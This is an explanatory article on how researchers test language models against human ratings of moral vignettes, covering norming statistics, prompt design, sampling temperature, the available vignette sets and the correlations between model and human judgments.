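# Testing language models against published human ratings of moral vignettes

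## What is a normed moral vignette, and how is a model tested against one?

A moral vignette is a short written scenario, often a single sentence, that describes an act for people to judge. Psychologists use vignettes to study moral judgment because researchers can change one detail, give the two versions to comparable groups, and see whether their judgments differ. Many vignettes describe everyday misconduct, such as cheating at cards or spreading a rumour about a colleague. Others are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five railway workers unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one.

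Several research groups have published sets of vignettes with people's average answers. More recently, researchers have put the same vignettes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with the human averages. How much a match or mismatch means depends on what went into the human averages and how the researchers questioned the model.

### Why psychologists norm their materials

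A norming study collects ratings of a fixed set of items from many people, so that later researchers can reuse the items and know beforehand how people tend to respond. The published statistics for each item, called its norms, are usually a mean rating, often with a standard deviation, and sometimes percentages. Norms are also used outside moral research. Language researchers, for example, have long used norms for how familiar a word is or at what age people learn it.

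For years, many laboratories that studied sacrificial dilemmas borrowed the same early collection of stories, which no one had validated. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) examined these stories in *Moral judgment reloaded* and found faults that are easy to miss. In a story about an overheating nuclear plant, the person the reader must consider killing was the foreman, and the plant had suspected safety failings, so readers had a reason to blame him that other stories did not supply. Some questions used the word "kill" and others "save", although earlier experiments had found that "kill" pushes people towards doing nothing and "save" towards acting. Christensen and colleagues suspected that such differences in wording might partly explain a key finding about emotion in moral judgment.

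Norms also save each new team from writing and testing its own items, provided that the old ones are still usable, which they often are not. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Impression formation stimuli*, criticized some existing sets for relying on the opinions of a few judges and others for being dated, since raters today may not know how to interpret a description of a man replacing the ribbon on his typewriter.

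### One vignette, from sentence to published mean

Mickelberg and colleagues produced a set of 160 statements, each describing an action by an anonymous Person X, such as "Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in." They wrote 94 of the statements and adapted 66 from earlier studies. They deliberately covered a wide range of actions, from selling one's house to fund a local programme for the needy, through buying a loaf of bread, to arson.

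The team recruited 400 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Trial runs had shown that people tired after 40 statements, so each person rated 40, in random order, and 100 people rated each statement. The instructions explained that every statement described a different person, which made it less likely that one misdeed would affect how raters judged the next act. Raters scored how morally bad or good each behaviour was on a scale from −4 (very morally bad) through 0 (neutral) to 4 (very morally good). They also scored each statement for what it showed about the person's competence, how informative it was and how believable it was.

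Before averaging the ratings, researchers look for raters who were not paying attention. They often use an attention check, a question included only to catch people who are not reading. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, recruited 400 raters for a similar task and dropped those who failed such a check, leaving 374. Mickelberg and colleagues instead looked for people who gave nearly the same rating throughout, and found nobody unusual enough to flag.

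The elevator statement came out with a mean morality rating of −2.08 and a standard deviation of 1.64.

The standard deviation measures how much people's ratings differ. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, where the average is taken by dividing by one less than the number of raters. If ratings of the elevator act followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would lie between −3.7 and −0.4, so some people thought it nearly as bad as an act can be and others barely objected. By contrast, setting fire to the community hall at night has a mean of −3.67 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Hardly anyone disagrees about that act, though ratings so close to the bottom of the scale have little room to vary anyway. Pocketing the $50 from a found wallet has a mean close to the elevator act's, −2.35, but a larger standard deviation, 1.88.

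The standard error, which is easily confused with the standard deviation, measures how precisely the study has estimated the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, which for the elevator statement is 1.64 divided by 10, or about 0.16. If the team could ask everyone in the population it sampled from, the mean would probably fall within about two standard errors of the sample mean, between −2.4 and −1.8. Recruiting more raters shrinks the standard error towards zero, while the standard deviation settles at the real extent of disagreement.

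The number of raters therefore matters a good deal when someone treats a published mean as the human answer. *A Brief Assessment Tool for Investigating Facets of Moral Judgment* reports new norms for a set of vignettes drawn from real-life memories. About 220 people rated each subset, compared with 30 raters in the original study. For an item with the elevator statement's standard deviation, that change would cut the standard error from 0.30 to 0.11.

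Schröder and colleagues put the same elevator statement to new American raters and obtained a mean of −2.36, with a standard deviation of 1.78. About half of their 374 raters would have seen this wording (the others rated altered versions), which makes the standard error about 0.13. Chance alone could easily produce the 0.28 gap between the two studies, but the question may also have contributed, since the second study asked how "ethical" the act was and the first how "morally good". Either way, a model that scored the elevator act at −2.3 would not obviously be wrong.

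### Ratings and endorsement rates

In some norming studies, participants answer yes or no instead of giving a rating. They read a trolley story, for example, and say whether diverting the trolley is permissible or whether they would do it. The researchers then publish the endorsement rate, which is the share who say yes. If 80 of 100 people say yes, the rate is 80%, with a standard error of about four percentage points. A yes/no item needs no separate standard deviation, because the rate already determines how divided people are, from unanimous at 0% or 100% to most divided at 50%.

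Graded ratings keep information that yes/no verdicts lose. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), give the example of murder and lying. Most people would call both immoral but consider murder far worse, and a yes/no question scores the two alike. Christensen and colleagues preferred a scale because it also shows how torn people are over a dilemma, which a forced choice hides. But a mean of 0 on a graded scale may come from indifferent raters or from two camps at opposite ends, and only the standard deviation or the full set of ratings can distinguish these cases.

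The wording of the question matters in both formats. Christensen and colleagues cite work in which people judged the same transgressions more severely when asked whether they were "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when asked whether they were "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Other studies found that people answer "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" differently. Because a norm records answers to one question, a model tested against it has to be asked the same question.

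### Putting the vignette to a model

The usual test of a model begins by copying the instruction from the human study. Schröder and colleagues gave their models the text that their human raters had read, including a warning that some of the behaviours might seem bizarre. They then added several example scenarios with ratings, followed by the new scenarios to be rated. The text given to a model is called a prompt. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples before the real question, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

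Filled in with the elevator statement, and with two statements from the Mickelberg set serving as examples, a prompt of this kind reads roughly as follows:

> You will see a number of different behaviours. Give each a number from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). A few may strike you as odd or oddly worded. That is intentional. Take it that the behaviour really happened, however unlikely it sounds, and rate it.
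>
> Person X set fire to the community hall in the middle of the night. Rating: −3.67
>
> Person X sneezed loudly in an important meeting. Rating: −0.11
>
> Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in. Rating:

The model then continues the text with a number. Dillion and colleagues set aside 16 rated statements from the Mickelberg set as examples and tested the model on 464 other scenarios. According to the forum post *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, the published illustration of their prompt shows four of the 16 examples, drawn at random.

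Examples show the model the answer format, but they also reveal how human raters used the scale, for instance that arson averaged about −3.7 and a sneeze about zero. This reveals part of what the test measures. The examples also in effect steer the model towards estimating what a group would say, because a rating like −3.67 is an average that no single rater could have chosen on a scale of whole numbers.

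Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a zero-shot prompt with a published set of vignettes about moral violations. The prompt presents one vignette, lists five options from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and tells the model to reply with the option's number alone, adding any comment on the next line. This order is sensible because a model generates text from left to right, so a comment written after the number cannot influence the rating.

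Each vignette normally goes to the model in a separate call, a single request that a program sends through an application programming interface (API). Within one conversation, earlier questions and answers remain part of the text the model responds to, and they can shift later ratings. Earlier items can also influence human raters, but random ordering evens out the effect across a hundred people. When sending a whole list at once, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, suggest sending it again in a different order. If the two sets of estimates correlate below 0.96, the items are probably affecting one another. Ordinary chat windows are even less suitable because they may add hidden instructions from the provider, and, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out, some carry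 over memories from earlier sessions.

Some studies give a model a set of vignettes instead of a single one. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) studied judgments about whether someone had broken a rule. They gave each of 240 separate instances of a model the same 16 cases that one human participant would see, so each instance took the place of one person.

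### Repeated sampling and temperature

A model can give different answers to the same question. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

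Suppose that at temperature 1 a model rates an act on the 0-to-4 scale as 3 with probability 0.6, as 4 with probability 0.3 and as 2 with probability 0.1. The average rating is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The probability of a 3 rises to 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at temperature 2. The average hardly changes (3.17 at temperature 0.5 and 3.14 at temperature 2), but the standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.71. In a case like this, the choice of temperature matters much more for comparing spreads than for comparing averages.

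Nunes and colleagues report that some earlier researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, while others left it at the provider's default or picked a value for each model. They themselves tried ten temperatures per model and kept the one whose standard deviations were closest to those of the human sample. The chosen values ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.8 for GPT-4o, which shows that the same temperature can have very different effects in different models. After this tuning, a similar spread is no longer independent evidence that the model varies as people do, but any remaining mismatch is stronger evidence that it does not. Some newer models do not let the user change the temperature.

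Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and recording how its answers vary. Schröder and colleagues repeated each query 10 times. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of moral vignettes in several languages, used 10 to 20 runs per vignette at temperature 1, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used five at the default settings. Repeats are useful even at temperature zero, because small numerical differences in the provider's computers or an unannounced model update can change an answer.

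Sampling is unnecessary when the provider discloses the probabilities. Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the products, which gives 3.2 in the example above. Only some of the models in his study allowed this, so he averaged ten separate answers for the others.

The standard deviation of these repeated answers measures how much one system varies when asked the same question, while the human standard deviation measures how much a hundred people disagree. The two are different kinds of measure, even if a table lists them side by side.

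### Refusals, exclusions and the comparison

Some replies contain no usable rating because the model declines to judge, returns nothing, or discusses the vignette without choosing a number. Researchers usually drop these replies. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* dropped refusals, which made up about 1.3% of the planned answers, along with empty and unreadable replies. For yes/no dilemmas, some researchers count evasive discussion and outright refusal as separate categories alongside yes and no, because an endorsement rate calculated only from clear answers can mislead if clear answers are rare.

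Exclusions can be much heavier than that. Nunes and colleagues gave their models the same attention check as their human participants. They discarded 992 of GPT-4o's 3,840 answers for failing the check and another 64 for not being valid ratings. Three of the 118 people who completed the survey failed the check. If a model fails or refuses more often on some vignettes than on others, the remaining answers are a skewed sample, so readers need to know how many answers are missing and for which vignettes.

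Each vignette then has a human mean from the norming study and a model mean from the repeated runs. Most studies summarise these pairs with a Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely they follow a straight line. Kirgis also subtracted the human mean from the model's rating for each vignette, which shows whether a model is harsher or more lenient than people, as it can be even when the correlation is high.

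### Two purposes

Researchers run this test for two reasons, and Dillion and colleagues state both. The first is to see whether a model could replace human participants. Surveys cost money and people get bored, while a model can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a growing literature that uses models as synthetic participants. More modest uses include testing draft questions on a model before people see them and estimating norms for items that nobody has rated yet.

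The other purpose is to learn about the model. Kirgis argues that people increasingly consult these systems on personal and political matters, so the public has an interest in knowing what moral judgments the systems produce and how closely those resemble people's own. For this purpose, researchers compare the model's ratings with the human norms and do not propose replacing the human raters.

Whether a difference from human ratings counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. If a model judges disloyalty more leniently than people do, it is a poor substitute for survey respondents, but the difference is a useful finding for someone studying the model's moral outlook. The purpose also affects the design. A researcher who wants a cheap substitute has good reason to include rated examples in the prompt if they bring the model's answers closer to human ones, but one who wants to know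 how the model judges without guidance would leave them out because they influence its answers.

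## Which vignette sets have published human norms, and what do the norms record?

Of the six vignette sets discussed here, three consist of sacrificial dilemmas and three describe everyday conduct. For testing a model, this difference matters less than how much rating data was published with each set. Every individual rating can be downloaded for one set, only averages are available for others, and the oldest has no norms at all.

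### Sacrificial dilemmas, before and after repair

Many laboratories borrowed unvalidated stories from Greene and colleagues, who brought sacrificial dilemmas into brain research in 2001. According to Christensen and colleagues, Greene's group classed a dilemma as personal if the proposed act would do serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and would do more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing a stranger off a footbridge so that his body stops a trolley is personal, while pulling a switch to divert the trolley is impersonal. Greene's group found that people took longer to approve a personal harm than to refuse one, and explained the delay as slow reasoning competing with a quick emotional response.

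This finding disappeared when McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 without what they called "poorly endorsed items". Greene's group had come to recommend using only some of the stories, but did not collect norms for those either. Anyone who gives the 2001 set to a model therefore has to take the human figures from a later study that used the same stories.

To fix problems in the collection, Christensen and colleagues took 48 dilemmas from Greene's set and another team's revision of it. They dropped both versions of a story that relied on implausible acrobatics and edited the rest into 23 stories, each with a personal and an impersonal version. In four stories they rewrote background details that could bias readers for or against a character, such as the nuclear plant's poor safety record. They moved "kill" and "save" from the final question to the paragraph before it, so that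 every reader sees both words at the same point. They also shortened the stories, and the longest in their English version is 169 words, compared with 254 in the earlier revision.

Older sets mixed killing with stealing and lying, and a lie may look milder to someone who has just read about a killing. Every story in the new set offers the same choice between killing one person and letting a larger number die. The team also deleted from two stories a promise that nobody would ever find out, because it invites readers to think about punishment. They did not equalise the number of people saved, which ranges from five to thousands.

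They then sorted the dilemmas by four factors that earlier research had linked to moral judgment:

- **Personal force:** the protagonist either does the harm directly or only sets off a process that ends in it.
- **Who benefits:** the protagonist's own life may be among those at stake, or only other people's lives.
- **Avoidability:** some victims would have died anyway, like a patient thrown from a failing helicopter that would otherwise crash with everyone aboard. Others, like the worker on the trolley's side track, were safe until the protagonist acted.
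- **Intention:** the harm may be the means of saving the others, as when the protagonist uses someone's body to break through burning debris. Or it may be a side effect, as when a hatch that the protagonist opens to let in oxygen falls on someone's head.

Forty-three Spanish-speaking students read all 46 dilemmas in random order. Each dilemma ended with a question of the form "Do you … so that …?", and the students answered on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). All four factors affected their answers.

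| Factor | Students more willing | Mean | Students less willing | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Indirect harm | 4.72 | Direct harm | 4.07 | 0.65 |
| Avoidability | Victim would die anyway | 4.63 | Victim would have lived | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| Intention | Death is a side effect | 4.55 | Death is the means | 4.24 | 0.31 |
| Who benefits | Protagonist and others | 4.51 | Only others | 4.28 | 0.23 |

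The evidence is weakest for the effect of who benefits, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) and depends on personal force. A threat to the protagonist's own life made students more willing to do indirect harm (4.94 against 4.49) but made almost no difference to direct harm (4.08 against 4.06). Intention mattered mainly for direct harm, where students were clearly less willing to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect (3.81 against 4.33). For indirect harm, the gap was about a fifth as large and too small to be reliable (4.66 against 4.77). When the protagonist's own life was at stake, students were even slightly more willing to use the death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

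Patterns like these are a stricter test than a list of averages, because a model could get the averages roughly right and still not respond to the factors as people do. But the patterns rest on few stories. Four factors with two values each make 16 types of dilemma, so 46 dilemmas leave fewer than three per type on average, and the team could not fill the types evenly because it was adapting existing material. An odd detail in one story could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a factor.

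Christensen and colleagues also asked 62 other students to rate how emotionally arousing and how negative each dilemma was, without asking for a moral judgment. The first group was less willing to make the sacrifice in dilemmas that these students rated as more arousing. Across the 46 dilemmas, the arousal ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in willingness.

The team published the dilemmas in English, French, German, Spanish, Catalan and Danish, but all of these ratings come from people who read the Spanish version. A researcher who gives a model the English text is therefore comparing its ratings with those of students who read the Spanish text. Christensen and colleagues encourage others to collect ratings for the remaining versions.

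Lotto and Sarlo's *A New Set of Moral Dilemmas* (2014) gives norms from 120 undergraduates for 60 newly written dilemmas. Thirty resemble the footbridge case, where one person's death is the means of saving more people. The other thirty resemble the trolley case, where the death is a foreseen but unintended consequence. In half of each group, the protagonist's own life is at risk. For each dilemma, the norms record the share of participants who said yes to the proposed act, how long they took to decide, how morally acceptable they found the act, and how they felt while deciding. Manfrinati, Sarlo and Lotto's *Un nuovo set di 60 dilemmi morali* (2013) gives Italian norms with the same kinds of measure for 60 dilemmas and 15 fillers.

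Recording both the yes/no choice and the acceptability rating is useful because one can change without the other. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (2017), Cellini, Lotto and colleagues gave 60 young adults trolley-type and footbridge-type dilemmas in the morning and again in the late afternoon. In the morning, the participants chose the sacrifice in 56% to 60% of trolley-type dilemmas, depending on the group, and in 6% to 14% of footbridge-type ones. In the afternoon, they rated the sacrifice as less acceptable but chose it about as often.

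### Norms for everyday conduct

In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) remark that hardly anyone except a drone operator in combat would ever have to make a trolley-type decision. They prefer a set of vignettes that Knutson and colleagues published in 2010. A hundred Californians aged 40 to 60 had told 758 stories from their own lives in response to cue words such as "guilty", "honest" and "unfaithful". Knutson's team condensed these into 312 first-person vignettes averaging about 43 words. In one, the narrator recalls lending money to a friend, a struggling musician.

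Thirty people, with an average age of about 27, rated every vignette on 13 seven-point scales, giving 4,056 ratings per person. The scales covered moral appropriateness, emotional intensity, emotional aversion, harm, benefit to oneself, benefit to others, premeditation, illegality, violation of social norms, how social the event was, how often such things happen, and how familiar the event was personally and in general.

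The thirteen scales overlap, so they are not thirteen separate tests of a model. Knutson's team ran a factor analysis, which finds scales that rise and fall together, on ten of them and found three underlying factors: norm violation, social affect and intention. Yazdanpanah and colleagues reproduce the American loadings, which show how strongly each scale is associated with a factor. On the norm violation factor, the loading is 0.95 for the violation of social norms and −0.96 for moral appropriateness. People rating the vignettes were in effect answering nearly the same question twice, so a model that matched their ratings on one of these two scales would probably match them on the other.

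The larger renorming mentioned in the previous section covers 117 of the 312 vignettes. Its 661 raters were students at one Midwestern university. The researchers also reworded 11 of the scales and reversed the end points for legality and social norms, so anyone who mixes the old and new figures without checking could get the sign wrong.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, are based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral concerns fall into a few broad categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The set contains 132 single sentences of 14 to 17 words, each beginning "You see" and describing someone else's conduct. Most were written to violate one category and no other. For example, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon (fairness), or a teenager urinates in a crowded wave pool (sanctity). The other 16 are controls that describe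 odd but harmless behaviour, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon.

Raters scored each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), then picked the main reason it was wrong or said that it was not. The developers kept a scene only if at least 60% of raters picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any other one. Average scores for violations ranged from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for sanctity, while the controls averaged 0.2.

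Qualtrics recruited these raters from a national online panel in the United States, but the developers admitted only people aged 18 to 40, to match the participants in earlier brain-imaging studies. They also balanced the sample to include equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The sample was therefore not nationally representative, though some later papers describe it that way. About 616 people took part over three waves, and each rated 14 to 16 scenes, giving roughly 30 raters per scene. In a second study, 416 people who had passed attention checks each rated all 132 scenes. The developers used those ratings to test whether the scenes grouped by foundation as intended, but the norms they printed for each scene come from the first study's groups of roughly 30 raters.

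*‘It’s not just immoral!’* (Moreno-Gata, Rodríguez-Torres and colleagues, 2025) criticises making raters choose a single reason, because one act can violate several foundations at once. For the study, 302 people in Spain rated some 60 behaviours on every foundation separately. The criticism applies more to the foundation labels than to the wrongness ratings. But the set's developers discarded scenes that raters classified in different ways, so it contains fewer morally mixed cases than everyday life does.

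Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak (2023), in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, gave 21 of the scenes to Polish women. They changed one scene, in which an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, to feature a Polish ambassador in Germany. They also numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, so comparing a model's 0-to-4 ratings directly with theirs would make the model look one point too lenient on every item.

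Mickelberg and colleagues drew on care, fairness and loyalty when writing their 160 behaviour statements, but they did not design the set to separate moral foundations. It has 48 statements about good deeds, 48 about bad deeds, 40 about competence or incompetence, and 24 neutral ones. Including good deeds is unusual, since the Moral Foundations Vignettes range only from harmless to very wrong.

The statements also have believability ratings, which are useful because some of the worst acts are hard to believe. Pushing an amputee in front of a train has a mean morality score of −3.78 but a believability of only 2.69 out of 8. An affair with a best friend's wife scored −3.40 for morality and 6.84 for believability. *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of how people react to retracted accusations, uses the affair as an act that is both clearly immoral and plausible. Its neutral statement is about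 someone who cannot pronounce the dishes on a fancy menu, which scored 0.06 for morality and 6.75 for believability.

### What a later user can recover

The table lists what each team published for individual items, and whether that is enough to compare a model's spread with people's.

| Set | Items | Raters | Moral question and scale | Published for each item | Can spread be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
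| Greene and colleagues, 2001 | Dilemmas about killing, stealing and lying | No norming sample | Is the act appropriate? | No norms | No |
| Christensen and colleagues | 46 sacrificial dilemmas | 43 Spanish-speaking students | Do you do it? 1 to 7 | Judgment, reaction time, arousal, valence | Not from the figures in the article |
| Lotto and Sarlo | 60 sacrificial dilemmas | 120 undergraduates | Yes or no, plus acceptability | Share saying yes, decision time, acceptability, feelings | Yes, for the yes/no answers |
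| Knutson and colleagues, 2010 | 312 vignettes from real memories | 30 adults | 13 scales, 1 to 7 | Mean ratings | Best tried with the 117 renormed vignettes, whose data are online |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes, 2015 | 132 one-sentence scenes | About 30 Americans per scene, aged 18 to 40 | How wrong? 0 to 4 | Mean wrongness, share choosing each foundation | No |
| Mickelberg and colleagues | 160 behaviour statements | 100 Americans per statement | How bad or good? −4 to 4 | Mean and standard deviation, with the data online | Yes |

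The Moral Foundations Vignettes are popular, but their norms give a mean wrongness rating, to one decimal place, with no standard deviation. The mean does limit how large the standard deviation can be. On a 0-to-4 scale, ratings with a mean of m vary most when everyone chooses either 0 or 4, and the standard deviation is then the square root of m × (4 − m). The scene with the highest mean, 3.8, has a politician spending federal tax money on an extension to his home. Its standard deviation cannot be much above 0.9, so raters must have largely agreed. The scene in which a woman refuses to stand for a judge has a mean of 2.0, so its standard deviation could be anywhere from 0, if everyone chose the midpoint, to about 2, if half the raters saw nothing wrong and half thought it extremely wrong. The mean is least informative about agreement in the middle of the scale, where people are most likely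 to disagree.

The share of raters who picked "not morally wrong" gives a little information about disagreement. It was 13% for the judge. For a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, it was 29% and the mean rating was 1.5, so people evidently disagreed about that scene. But with 30 raters, each person accounts for about three percentage points, and the shares don't show how the other ratings were spread between mildly and extremely wrong. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reproduces human disagreement on these scenes has to collect new human ratings.

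In the article by Christensen and colleagues, many of the means appear next to very small numbers labelled as standard deviations, such as 0.142 for direct harm that saves the protagonist. Elsewhere in the article the same 0.142 is labelled as a standard error, which must be correct. With 43 participants, the standard deviation would be about 6.6 times as large, or 0.93. A reader who accepted the first label would conclude that the students were nearly unanimous, and would then find almost any model too variable. The 0.93 describes how much the students' averages over a whole group of dilemmas differ, not the spread of opinion on one dilemma.

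Yes/no norms avoid these problems because they don't require a separate standard deviation. Lotto and Sarlo's set is therefore well suited to testing whether a model's yes/no answers split in the same proportions as people's.

Raw data are better still, as the statements of Mickelberg and colleagues show. The statement about a babysitter who shakes a baby so hard that it suffers brain damage has a mean rating of −3.55 and a standard deviation of 1.35, twice that of the statement about arson at the community hall. People are probably not that much more divided about the baby. Two or three of the 100 raters choosing +4, perhaps because they misread the scale, would be enough to produce the figure. Readers can't tell careless answers from real dissent using the published standard deviation, but they can check the individual ratings, which the team posted on the Open Science Framework, a public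 archive for research data.

Studies of models often pool several sets to get more items, as Dillion and colleagues did for their 464 scenarios. Pooling loses information, because the items can be compared only on a statistic reported for every set, usually the mean.

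## How closely do models match the average human rating?

Dillion and colleagues, who at first doubted that a language model could reproduce people's moral judgments, tested GPT-3.5 on 464 scenarios from five published papers. Two of the papers supplied the Moral Foundations Vignettes and the statements about Person X. The other three dealt with employees' misconduct outside work, whether bad deeds seem less wrong when people encounter them repeatedly, and how audiences judge the characters in a story. The acts ranged from stealing a parking space and yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car.

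With 16 rated examples in its prompt, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, gave scores that correlated with the human means at r = 0.95. A straight line fitted to those scores would account for about 90% of the variation in the human means (r² = 0.90). Older models had reached r = 0.79 on a cruder task, in which the ratings recorded only whether an act was immoral. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a language model built for moral judgment.

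In the Mickelberg data, the model's ratings correlated with those of men, women and each age group compared at r above 0.93. But if the groups largely agree on which acts are worse, any model that matches the overall means will also match each group's means, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem.

GPT-3.5's ratings differed from people's on two kinds of scenario. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The first case sets team loyalty against good sportsmanship, and the second sets the harm of killing against the protection of one's comrades and country. Dillion and colleagues suggested that models have trouble with such conflicts but do well when the text makes the relevant features plain, such as an intentional act, the damage it causes, and a vulnerable victim.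 A model that detects these features can put most of the 464 acts in about the right order without weighing competing considerations.

The explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the results, and a few misjudged items are not enough to test it. Dillion and colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote" and advised psychologists to let data from models shift their expectations only slightly. They saw models as useful for refining hypotheses and double-checking results from human participants.

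### Newer models on similar items

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a changed version of 72 of the old scenarios, altering how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. They then collected new ratings of all 144 scenarios from 727 Americans. The models' correlation with the average human rating ranged from 0.93 for a later version of GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Every model reached 0.97 or 0.98 on the old scenarios and between 0.89 and 0.95 on the new ones. Familiarity with the published scenarios might explain the drop, but the models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

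The team also reported the average squared error, which was lowest for Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B (0.57), compared with 1.00 for GPT-5 and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. The square roots of these figures put the models' typical misses at about 0.75, 1.0 and 1.4 points on the −4 to 4 scale. When the team split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' means for a scenario differed by only 0.23 points on average. The models' figures are not directly comparable with this one, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses. But even Qwen's average miss would be about 0.6 if its errors followed a bell curve, so a second group of people still matched the first much more closely than any of the models did.

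Newer models have done even better on a different set of items. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. Each of the 68 sentences has a mean rating from 41 people on a scale from −10 to 10. Donating a kidney to save a stranger's life scored 9.05, and selling counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients scored −8.14. The models rated ten randomly chosen sentences at a time over 100 rounds, so each act appeared alongside others, much as it would for a person working through a list.

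GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with the human moral ratings at r = 0.99. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.98, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.97. Of more than thirty chat models, only Gemma 2 9B fell below 0.97, at 0.91.

These figures are all so high that they do little to show which models judge better. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The 68 sentences also amount to only 17 acts, because the grammatical mistakes hardly affected people's moral ratings. Some of the acts, such as a planned attack on a crowded venue, are extreme. The same sentences did separate the models when the question was about grammar, with correlations with human ratings ranging from r = 0.48 for Gemma 2 9B to r = 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.6.

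Cho and colleagues also looked inside some of the smaller models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 48 sentences about good deeds and over 48 about bad ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that runs from bad to good. The positions of the 464 older scenarios along this direction correlated with the mean human ratings. When the researchers reversed that component of the activity in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. A single broad signal for good and bad therefore seems to account for a good part of the match. Such a signal would be enough to rank arson below sneezing in a meeting, but it may be too crude for cases in which the good and the bad nearly cancel out.

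Studies from later in 2026 examine motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), 867 people in two samples and five models judged someone who either kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it internally, externally or in public. The models judged the conduct much as people did but differed about why the person acted. The correlations are imprecise because each is based on only four averages, one per version of the story. For one motive, the wish to help others, the margin of error covers most of the possible range of r. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), whose title gives the main result, includes Claude Fable 5.1 and three other Claude models, which the researchers ran in October 2026. These data are newer than any in the comparisons of wrongness ratings described above, but they cover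 a single scenario and again concern motives.

### Finely balanced cases

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses very different items. It takes 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral permissibility from 24 cognitive science papers, including the dilemma study by Christensen and colleagues. Researchers wrote these stories to find out what sways people's judgments, and changing a few words can make a large difference. In one causal story, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It took both children's weight to break the horse, but people tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

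The team collected 25 yes/no answers to each story. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Of the 62 moral stories, 23 were labelled yes, 10 no and 29 ambiguous. They sorted each model's answers into the same three categories and counted how often the model's labels matched the human ones.

GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Text-davinci-003, which had reached r = 0.95 in Dillion and colleagues' 2023 study, matched people on 20.2% of the moral stories. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have matched people on 29 of the 62 moral stories, or 47%, which is better than any of the models.

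Part of the shortfall comes from the human labels. With 25 raters, a story that splits the population evenly has nearly a one in four chance of being labeled "yes" or "no", so even a perfect model could not match every label. But the models also did poorly on the clear cases. Nie and colleagues calculated how often a model gave a higher probability of "yes" to a story that people approved than to one that they rejected. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. On the moral stories, GPT-4 scored 0.74 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.61.

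They also checked whether the models responded to the same details as people. For each factor, they calculated the difference in the average share of "yes" answers between stories with one value and stories with the other. People were more likely to approve a sacrifice when the protagonist's own life was among those at stake, while GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 tended to be less likely to approve it. People were less likely to approve harm done by personal force, and only GPT-4 and ChatGPT showed the same pattern. No model was clearly more likely to approve harm as a side effect than harm as a means.

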